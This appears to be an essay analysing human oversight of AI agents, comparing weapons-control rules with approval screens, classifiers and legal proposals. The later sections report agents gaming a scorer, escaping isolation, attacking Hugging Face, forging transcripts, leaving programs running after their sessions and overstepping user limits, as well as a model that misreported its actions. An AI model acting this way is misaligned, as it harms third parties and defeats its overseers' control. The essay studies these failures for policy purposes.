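Governments often require a human to oversee the algorithms that help them decide about benefits, bail or child protection. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that most of them require oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot provide, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and sometimes override it when it is right. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and blame the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

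Green proposes putting the burden of proof on agencies that want to use an algorithm. Before using it, they would have to show that it suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine their case and reject it.

Newer experiments support his doubts. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI that favoured some races over others. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. With a severely biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured in up to about 90% of cases, even though they had the candidates' CVs and were free to disagree.

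Beck and colleagues, in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), asked 2,784 people to check suggestions from an AI. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An employer who wants careful supervision should therefore make it as easy to object as to approve. Few approval screens do this, since approving lets the work continue and objecting stops it.

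### How programmers supervise their agents

Nearly all the data on supervising general agents come from programming, where people have used these agents most. A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer. Traditionally, it stops before each risky step until the user approves it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, but reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission requests.

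A 97% approval rate is hard to interpret by itself. It could reflect excellent supervision if 97% of the commands were harmless. Anthropic can see which button a user pressed, but not whether the user read the command first.

Experience seems to make people more willing to let an agent work without approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic data showing that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of the agent's work steps compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving everything beforehand to watching and stepping in. That may well be right, but people who complete 750 sessions probably differed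 from other users to begin with.

Researchers outside the companies have found a similar rate of interruption. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is one request and the agent's response to it). They objected afterwards in 45.7% of turns, for example by pointing out an error. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%.

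These users were clearly paying attention, but they still missed many problems. When the agent wrote nearly all the code in a session, that code had 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code humans wrote alone, yet users objected about as often as in other sessions. They may have objected to visible problems, such as a misplaced button. Most of their objections also came after the agent had finished, which is fine for a draft program but too late to stop an email or a payment. The sample consists of open-source programmers willing to share their logs, and people without technical training would probably supervise an agent less well.

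*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that failures in user review contributed to 105 of the problems. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains. The study covers only reports of trouble, so these numbers don't measure how often approval succeeds.

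### One dangerous command

Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure how often people approve dangerous commands, which the overall approval rate doesn't show. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks with an agent. In each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

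Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of programmers, had already suggested the hypothesis that people review requests less closely as requests accumulate in a session.

Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a classifier that blocks actions it judges destructive or irreversible. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. From Anthropic's figures one can work out how the two kinds of review overlapped:

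| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. In August, Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team users of its coding agent, and in October it announced that it would make it the default in most of its Claude apps too. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

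The company had a commercial reason to publish these results, since an agent that doesn't stop to ask is more pleasant to use and gets more done. The testers were working in an artificial environment, where they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. People guarding their own files would probably do better, but they would have to do several times better to match the classifier.

### Time, information, authority and attention

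Defenders of human control can reply that these failures discredit only a bad form of it. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide and no independent information. A programmer who approves "setup.py" hasn't been told what it does, and an employee may lack the authority to halt a system that the whole office depends on. None of this shows that a supervisor with enough time, information and authority would fail.

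Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of human supervision working. In 1983 he was the duty officer for the Soviet early-warning system when it reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. He had a few minutes to think, a second source of information and the courage to contradict the computer.

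The reply is largely right, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's testers, who could read the full command, were professionals, and were free to refuse. They seem to have lacked attention, which is hard to keep up when almost everything people review is harmless. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

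Some designs do improve detection. Wolfe's group later found that people were better at finding rare targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about a machine's advice and verify it independently. Adding only an explanation can make people trust the machine more without checking it any better.

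Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may also help. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people think harder about them, though plans also contain more to disagree with. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a proposed system for supervising coding agents, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred to check in at important milestones. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes that agents confirm the goal before starting, ask only about risky actions and make mistakes easy to undo, but leaves testing these ideas to future studies.

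### Compliance without control

Suppose a law requires a named employee to approve every payment an agent makes, and the agent requests ten fraudulent payments a year. If the employee does as well as Anthropic's testers, he will stop one or two of them. The firm will have complied with the law, but the agent's effects will not be much more predictable. The law will not have improved accountability either, because the employee is only what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system he had little control over.

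The weapons rule can fail in the same way. An army could satisfy a requirement of human judgement and control with an officer who approves targets all day and almost never refuses one. This considerably weakens the precedent for requiring a person to approve each action, but it matters much less for limits set in advance, which don't depend on anyone staying alert.

Replacing the human with a classifier solves only part of the problem. By Anthropic's figures, a law that required human approval and banned automated checks would have let through many more dangerous commands. But a classifier cannot be held responsible for what it allows, so the company that chose it must be. A classifier can also fail everywhere at once, like the weapons that share a software fault. Apollo Research, a British firm that tests AI systems for safety, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, and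 7% of the attacks got through even after Anthropic strengthened it.

A better law would require firms to show that their reviewers catch bad requests, instead of only requiring a signature. Inspectors could plant false requests among the real ones, as Anthropic's experimenters did, and require the reviewers to catch a stated share of them. A firm that failed would have to send its reviewers fewer requests, tell them more about each one or give the agent less power to do harm. The firm would have to pass with its normal staff and workload, because a rested expert's results on ten requests show very little about how a tired clerk would do on four hundred.

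## Which general agents would such a rule cover, and who has proposed one?

The same AI model can book hotels for one customer and adjust the valves in a chemical plant for another, so a law that restricts general agents has to specify which systems or actions it covers. Some writers have extended the idea of human control from weapons to other machines, and others have proposed limiting agency itself. Legislators have mostly regulated certain decisions and uses instead, whatever software is involved.

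### From the battlefield to the benefits office

Christof Heyns, the former UN rapporteur, made an early attempt to extend meaningful human control beyond weapons. *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) treats autonomous weapons as a test case for how much power people should hand to computers. Heyns notes that algorithms already influence who gets credit, how much tax people owe and who receives social benefits. If machines may decide to kill people, he asks, why shouldn't they take almost any other decision, including those of the courts? He concludes that meaningful human control should become a guiding principle for AI in general.

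The question supports this conclusion less than it seems to. A society that let machines kill would find it hard to object to their assessing taxes, but a ban on killing is not in itself a reason to ban them from tax assessment. Someone who thinks killing is uniquely grave can accept the weapons rule without extending it to other decisions.

Heyns's other argument extends more easily. The law of war sets a test for each individual attack, and he worries that every machine attack might pass it while people gradually lost control over war as a whole and stopped learning from it. He compares this to landmines. An army could conceivably use them lawfully in a particular case, but he thinks they deserved a ban because the risk of abuse was so high. A benefits office could lose control in the same gradual way. No single automated refusal would show the loss, but after ten years there might be nobody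 left in the office who could decide a difficult case. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about machine minds, unlike his objection that machines lack morality.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* adopts Heyns's principle under the name "responsible human oversight." It borrows a three-level scale of autonomy: pursuing objectives someone has set, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing objectives of one's own. The paper calls a system fully autonomous if it reaches the third level without responsible human oversight, and does not object to autonomous AI short of that.

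To apply this definition, a regulator would have to decide whether a system had developed a new objective or found a surprising way to pursue the old one. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was doing its task of researching medical spending. On the most natural reading, it was adapting to obstacles, so a ban on full autonomy wouldn't have covered it. Some of the paper's twelve arguments, such as those about job losses, users' blind trust and attackers who tamper with training data, don't concern a system's objectives. They apply equally to less autonomous systems, so they support a broader rule than the paper proposes. The paper leaves the form of oversight to developers and others in each field.

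*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) applies meaningful human control to AI at the US defence department. DiNapoli, an army lawyer, limits his standard to AI that helps to develop, select or attack targets, and makes no argument about logistics, training or administration. The standard still reaches well beyond weapons, whereas the department's directive on autonomous weapons exempts unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. For example, the directive did not govern three American systems used at a technology demonstration in 2020: one compiled data from many sources, another recognised threats and produced coordinates, and the third matched targets with weapons.

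DiNapoli considers control meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. The standard is flexible enough to apply to almost any software. But it doesn't specify how much involvement in one role offsets less in another, so a company could claim that thorough testing made up for having no supervisor.

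### Limiting agency itself

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, start from the software. The authors work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they distinguish five levels according to how much a model controls the program around it:

1. The program displays the model's output, which has no effect on what the program does next.
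2. The model chooses between paths that a developer has written.
3. The model chooses a tool and what to put into it.
4. The model decides which step to take next and whether to continue.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

They would stop short of the fifth level. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent at the fifth level writes its own code and can cause security breaches that no developer foresaw.

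Mitchell and colleagues say that AI agents are not known to have mental states, and doubt that they have agency in the philosophical sense. Their limit doesn't depend on this, because the behavior of a program that writes its own code would be no easier to predict if the program had beliefs and desires. Like the UN's paragraph 25, the limit refers only to what a system is capable of doing.

The limit's scope is less clear. Mitchell and colleagues write that a fully autonomous agent can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints," but their list of levels counts any model that creates and executes new code as fully autonomous. The list would cover nearly every coding agent in use, even one that works on an isolated copy of a project and asks before each command. The narrower definition would exclude that agent, but regulators would then have to decide which constraints are good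 enough. Under either definition, an agent with only email and payment tools stays at the fourth level, outside the limit, however much money it can move. Yet Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, is most worried about systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes strict liability and the heaviest safety requirements for their developers. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, so it would face lighter rules. Aguirre would also cap the computing power for any model at 10²⁷ operations in training and 10²⁰ operations per second in use.

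Inspectors can check a cap on computing by counting chips and measuring electricity, but they would struggle to check a software setting. However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it, and a fairly modest model can do a lot of damage if its user gives it passwords to sensitive systems. Aguirre's reasons for a cap include the fear that superhuman systems would escape human control, which he bases partly on the goals they might pursue. He also fears that they would concentrate power and replace people, and those reasons would still hold if he were wrong about their goals.

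*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a paper led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. The paper argues that an agent is dangerous only if it has all three parts. It proposes an alternative, Scientist AI, which would be intelligent but have no goals and would produce only estimates of how probable an answer is. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

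Reducing what a system can do is useful whatever the system is like inside, but removing its goals makes sense as a safety measure only if it has goals or could acquire them. The proposal doesn't assume that systems are malicious, because the paper expects harm from systems that are simply trying to achieve something. It also doesn't assume that harm is likely. The paper appeals to the precautionary principle, which it interprets as requiring careful evaluation before anyone runs a very severe risk of unknown probability.

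The paper also admits that a user could turn Scientist AI back into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. A short program could do this automatically. A ban on building agents would therefore have to cover the software around a model as well as the model.

| Proposal | What it limits | Main grounds | Does it need a claim about goals? |
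|---|---|---|---|
| Heyns | AI of any kind that replaces human decisions | Dignity, accountability, long-term control | No |
| *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* | Systems that develop their own objectives without oversight | Misaligned values, among other risks | Yes |
| DiNapoli | AI in military targeting | Humanity in war, accountability | No |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that write and run their own code | Safety and security | No |
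| Aguirre | Systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent; very large amounts of computing | Loss of control, concentration of power | Partly |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | Goal-directedness and the range of possible actions | Precaution against catastrophe | Yes, for removing goals |

The proposals that don't depend on claims about goals cover anything from a single military task to every use of AI, so legislators who agreed to leave goals aside would still have to decide which uses a rule should cover.

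### Laws that already require a human

The European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, contains the best-known rule of this kind. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that another law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. According to guidance from European regulators, token human involvement doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

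A company might try to avoid Article 22 by letting software effectively make a decision and having an employee sign off on it. In 2023 the EU's highest court made this harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a loan applicant's score, and the bank refused the loan. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. DiNapoli wants something similar for targeting, where the important choice may also come well before the official one.

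Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, border control and safety functions in critical infrastructure. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, but two people must normally confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it.

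An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act exempts military systems altogether.

The Act mostly classifies systems by their intended purpose, which makes it hard to classify an agent that has no particular purpose. An office agent isn't high-risk merely because it could sort job applications. But anyone who gives such a system a high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of its developer. A café owner who asks her agent to pick the best three of sixty applicants might take on those duties without knowing about the Act.

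In September 2026 California adopted a narrower rule, which bans dismissals decided by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, partly because he thought its notice requirements would burden even companies that used innocuous tools. The rule's effect will depend largely on how "alone" is interpreted, since a manager who confirms every dismissal without reading the file adds very little oversight.

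These laws show that legislators can require human involvement when they can name the decision that matters. None of the laws requires anyone to decide what a machine wants or understands. They also don't restrict agents as such, since even a simple formula in a spreadsheet could fall under Article 22.

### No equivalent of "select and engage"

Most definitions of autonomous weapons centre on attacking a target, an act that is grave, usually irreversible and already subject to international humanitarian law. Few diplomats doubted that regulation should focus on such attacks.

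A general agent has no single act comparable to a weapon's attack. It opens files, sends messages, runs commands and fills in forms, any of which may be trivial or disastrous depending on the circumstances. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that operations which seem safe individually could combine in harmful ways. For example, an agent might publish a clinic's staff rota on one web page and, on another, profiles of the nurses that include their home villages and photographs of their houses. A stalker who read both would know where a nurse lived and when she would come home.

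Requiring a human to take "the decision" doesn't help if nobody can say which decision is meant. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is directly involved if the process includes steering and switching the system on, but merely watches if the process is only keeping a safe distance. DiNapoli expects the problem to get worse as AI becomes more general, because one system will handle many tasks that used to have separate tools.

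The contrast with weapons is not absolute, because modern targeting is also spread over many people and programs. But investigators can work backwards from a strike, whereas the harm an agent does may have built up over months with no single event to start from.

### Three triggers and two tasks

A law could still require human involvement in certain actions. Three plausible triggers are irreversible actions, decisions about people, and access to critical systems.

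In the first, a housing association uses an agent to handle 300 repair requests a day. The agent reads tenants' messages, ranks the jobs, books contractors and tells tenants when to expect them. A mother reports damp in her son's bedroom. The agent sensibly puts burst pipes first, but new ones keep being reported, so the damp is still waiting after four months. By then the boy is in hospital with a lung infection.

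In the second case, a software company asks an agent to move its customers' records to a cheaper server. The agent copies the records but misses the attachments. It checks that the copies open, switches the customers over and deletes the originals. One customer, an ambulance service, kept apartment buildings' door codes in those attachments.

| Trigger | Repairs agent | Records agent |
|---|---|---|
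| Irreversible actions | Misses the damp, but catches every message to a tenant | Catches the deletion, along with thousands of temporary files |
| Decisions about persons | Catches the damp only if a place in the queue counts as a decision | Misses the lost door codes |
| Access to critical systems | Misses the damp | Misses the codes, unless the law also covers suppliers |

Requiring approval for irreversible actions works best for the records. The company could avoid needing approval by keeping the originals for a month, which would make the move reversible. The requirement fails for the damp because the association could have changed each day's ranking the next morning, and no single action caused the four months of irreversible delay. Sent messages are irreversible, so each would need approval, even one confirming a plumber's visit. If the agent sends three messages per request and a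 person needs 20 seconds to check each one, the checks will take five hours a day.

Decisions about persons are hard to identify. The agent never refused the mother anything, so a law that covered only refusals would miss her case. If every place in the queue counts as a decision about a tenant, a human has to review 300 decisions a day, which takes ten hours at two minutes each. The reviewer might still approve the ranking every day, because burst pipes are more urgent than damp.

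It is unclear which systems count as critical. A repairs queue doesn't sound like critical infrastructure, and the software company may not know that ambulance crews depend on its attachments. If the law covered every supplier to an emergency service, the company would need a human involved in everything its agent did, including correcting a typo on a help page.

Using all three triggers together would leave fewer gaps, but it would also combine their unnecessary interruptions. In the damp case, a much simpler rule would have worked better than any of them: no request may wait more than two weeks without a person looking at it. That rule is about housing and would be just as useful if a clerk managed the queue. Some of the best limits on agents may likewise come from people who know the agent's field, and those limits may never mention AI.

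### What restrictions would cost

The housing association could decide that an agent which needs fifteen hours of human review a day isn't worth having. Its staff would go back to sorting requests by hand, and people with burst pipes might wait longer. Restrictions therefore harm people too, though these people are harder to identify than the boy with the lung infection. Mitchell and colleagues list an agent that guides a blind person through busy staircases as one benefit. It would be useless if it had to wait for human approval before warning its user about the next step.

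Heyns accepts that his weapons rule could lead to more deaths if machines became better than soldiers at choosing lawful targets. He replies that human rights law forbids torture even when it might save lives, and that quality of life matters as well as survival. This is a reasonable answer for machines that kill people, but it can't justify much delay when an AI agent is doing a routine task such as booking a plumber.

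*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* considers the complaint that humans would become a bottleneck, and answers that removing them from the work entirely would make them redundant and take away their sense of value. That may be true of a doctor or a teacher, but it is much less convincing for someone who checks 900 messages a day, where the same concern for human value would be a reason to spare them the job.

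Mitchell and colleagues have a better reply. They say they found no clear benefit in full autonomy, and that systems which leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk. Since they wrote, programmers have come to rely heavily on agents that write and run code. Defenders of the proposal can answer that most of these agents work under some constraints and so aren't fully autonomous in the narrower sense. But then the dispute is about how tight the constraints must be, rather than whether to allow such agents.

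Defenders can also argue that a rule need not target a single act. DiNapoli compares meaningful human control to negligence law, under which courts compare a person's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Courts apply that standard to surgeons, drivers and roofers without a list of dangerous acts, and they could apply a duty of adequate control to the users of agents. This is probably the strongest reply for ordinary harms. However, courts develop such standards case by case, after somebody has been hurt. That gives little guidance to a company that wants to know today what its agent may do, and a regulator who fears a catastrophe can't wait for a lawsuit to set the standard.

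*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests another way to do without a list. In the short term, it proposes building a guardrail, a separate system that estimates how likely an agent's action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. This could distinguish a harmless deletion from a disastrous one, which a fixed trigger cannot. But a guardrail that judges each action separately could miss small risks that add up. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and an agent takes 1,000 actions that each have an independent chance of 1 in 100,000. The guardrail would allow every action, yet the chance of at least one serious harm would be about 1%. To catch this, it would have to keep a running total of the risk or judge the whole plan, and agents often change their plans as they work.

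A more modest defence is that no rule fits its purpose perfectly. A speed limit slows some drivers who would be safe at a higher speed, and it doesn't stop a drunk driver who stays within it. We accept speed limits because obeying them usually adds only a few minutes to a trip. Some limits on agents, such as a password that expires every evening, cause nearly as little inconvenience.

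## Does the weapons model hold when the system works around its limits?

A password that expires every evening limits an AI agent only if the agent doesn't find another one. People who write rules for autonomous weapons rarely face this problem, because a loitering munition such as the Harpy doesn't try to get out of the area its operators chose. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents got past the limits of a test and joined an attack on another company. Two months later, OpenAI shelved a new model, partly because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

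### Mistakes and workarounds

Critics of autonomous weapons mostly fear that a weapon will hit the wrong target, that a government will misuse it, or that it will obey too well, as Shany and Shereshevsky argue. Many people who want to limit general agents fear that an agent will work against the limits its users have set, which the weapon does not do in any of these three cases.

In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class autonomous weapons as misuse, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. They use a separate category, misalignment, for systems that pursue outcomes conflicting with what people wanted. One example is a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well during training and shows different priorities once it is in use. They add that most real risks will combine several categories.

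The fear that a system will work around its limits does sometimes come up in the weapons debate. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, described a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from scoring points. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had meant a thought experiment. An army that let a language-model agent control a drone might actually face this problem, so the risk depends more on the kind of system than on whether soldiers or civilians use it.

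A mistake and a workaround can look the same in a log, but a new limit affects them differently. Suppose an agent sometimes emails outsiders when it shouldn't. If it does so by mistake, blocking one address stops only the mistaken emails to that address. If it does so because this helps it finish its task, it will probably try a different address. This distinction is only about how the agent behaves.

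### What tests, supervision and off switches assume

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires a working loop in which people (or the systems they use) sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. A sensor failure, for example, can break the loop without a machine taking control.

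Several of the measures proposed for weapons rely on such a loop, and three of them assume that the machine doesn't interfere with it:

- Prediction from tests assumes that the system behaves in use as it did when people tested it. A Phalanx gun fires at a practice target just as it would at a missile, but a language model may behave differently if something in its input suggests a test. According to Chin and colleagues, Meta's safety policy lists awareness of evaluations and of monitoring among the abilities that could contribute to a loss of control.
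- Supervision assumes that the supervisor sees an accurate record, or at least one that the machine hasn't altered. The Patriot's computer misled its crew in 2003, but it wasn't adjusting its output to get a launch approved.
- Deactivation assumes that the off switch works and that stopping the machine stops what it was doing.

An enemy can attack all three from outside, and armies plan for that. They don't usually have to plan for the weapon doing it.

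### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. On 7 July 2026, it began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access, and compromised OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face.

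*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models write out before they act. OpenAI set the scope and could redact confidential information. It didn't pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of its models.

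ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into by the permitted route, which was unintended. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. They found they could leave each other messages in a shared system for installing software, and about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it.

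In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained this way. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answer. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

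Supervision failed early. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or didn't act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 4 July, earlier agents had overloaded the shared system and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the existing messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next evening the new agents were leaving messages for one another. The agents also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. All the known forgeries were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out better ones that they had missed.

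OpenAI can reply that it supervised badly and that better supervision would have worked. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have identified the incident as unsafe.

Stopping individual agents wouldn't have ended the project. Before their runs ended, some agents passed their notes to others, and some left programs that would report to the remaining agents afterwards. But activity dropped considerably after a large group of runs ended at once early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. An off switch for a whole group of agents may therefore work even when separate switches for each agent do not.

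Some agents also agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that agents will preserve themselves, but these agents did the opposite. The case for a group off switch therefore doesn't depend on whether each agent resists being turned off.

A few agents held back. One refused to join the attack, and another blocked a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. But over 90% of the agents that were already using the message board when the attack began soon took part. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

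One explanation is that the agents were too obedient. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Critics of autonomous weapons fear similar obedience, though here the orders came from other agents.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety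 concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Jain described a trade-off. The new model was less prone to "laziness", meaning it gave up less often when a task became difficult. But an agent that keeps trying after its first attempt fails will also meet more limits. Whereas a Harpy that can't find a radar just keeps circling, the agent looks for other routes, and some of those still open to it will be ones its user never meant to allow.

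These press accounts draw on a Wall Street Journal report and don't say how often the model overstepped, but Britain's AI Security Institute published rates for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain (tampering with code that other people will install) in 29.2% of simulated runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra continued after being told that anything not listed was out of scope.

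The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some results. The rates also reflect both ability and tendency, since a model too weak to complete an attack scores zero however often it tries. Still, they point to a difference from autonomous weapons. The objection that a weapon makes mistakes no longer applies if engineers make it good enough, but a more capable agent may cross its limits more often.

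Even with good monitoring, an agent can keep acting between the alert and the shutdown. Mint reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to be offline during training, reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. An agent taking 400 actions an hour would have taken about 1,000 more between the alert and the stop.

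### Can the findings do without motives?

People who investigate these incidents often describe agents in terms of knowledge, motives and intentions. METR (2026) rates incidents by "overreach", which it defines as how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask which "motives" led to the misbehaviour and how training produced them. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face engineer said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which sounds reassuring but is also a claim about its intentions.

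Most of the findings about the break-in can be restated as behaviour:

| Finding of Wijk and colleagues | Restated as behaviour |
|---|---|
| The attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" | Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wrote about getting information on the scorer or access to it |
| Agents knew that the attack was out of scope | Many wrote that it was out of scope and then carried on |
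| Agents were motivated to help their "peers" | They shared results, and some risked their own runs, with no benefit to their own scores |
| Agents "only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans" | A search of their written reasoning found little about hiding from people |

The first restatement keeps nearly everything a regulator needs, but it also shows how much the original claim depends on what the agents wrote. Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they classified the reasons using AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. The reasons also overlapped, since 89 of the same 100 agents wrote about finding solutions or records of earlier attempts.

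"Motivated" also implies that the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had already known how the scoring worked. We can state this prediction without mentioning motives, and experimenters could test it by telling new agents exactly how the scorer works. But nobody can test it on the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated that model and restricted access even for its own researchers.

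The second finding is useful in practice because it indicates that clearer instructions would probably not have stopped the agents, whether or not they knew anything in the human sense. OpenAI could have fixed a misreading that way, but one agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Another called the attack out of scope before concluding, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

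Restating the last finding distorts it the most. A search found little writing about deceiving people, but it may have missed some, and an agent can mislead people without writing about it first. Saying that the agents weren't motivated to deceive people is a much stronger claim, and it suggests that they would be honest elsewhere too. The agents did mislead people at times, for example by attaching innocent descriptions to harmful files.

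### A failure rate or a warning

Someone who doubts that AI systems have goals can accept all of this. They can treat GPT-6 Astra as a product that completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of the runs in one test, just as a brake might fail in some share of tests on wet roads. We would keep the car off the road until its makers had fixed it, without attributing goals to the brake, and a regulator could limit agents on the same basis.

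People who worry about misalignment reply that the agents at OpenAI, unlike a brake, adjusted their behavior to how they expected to be scored. If a system does this, a low failure rate may show only that it behaves well under test conditions.

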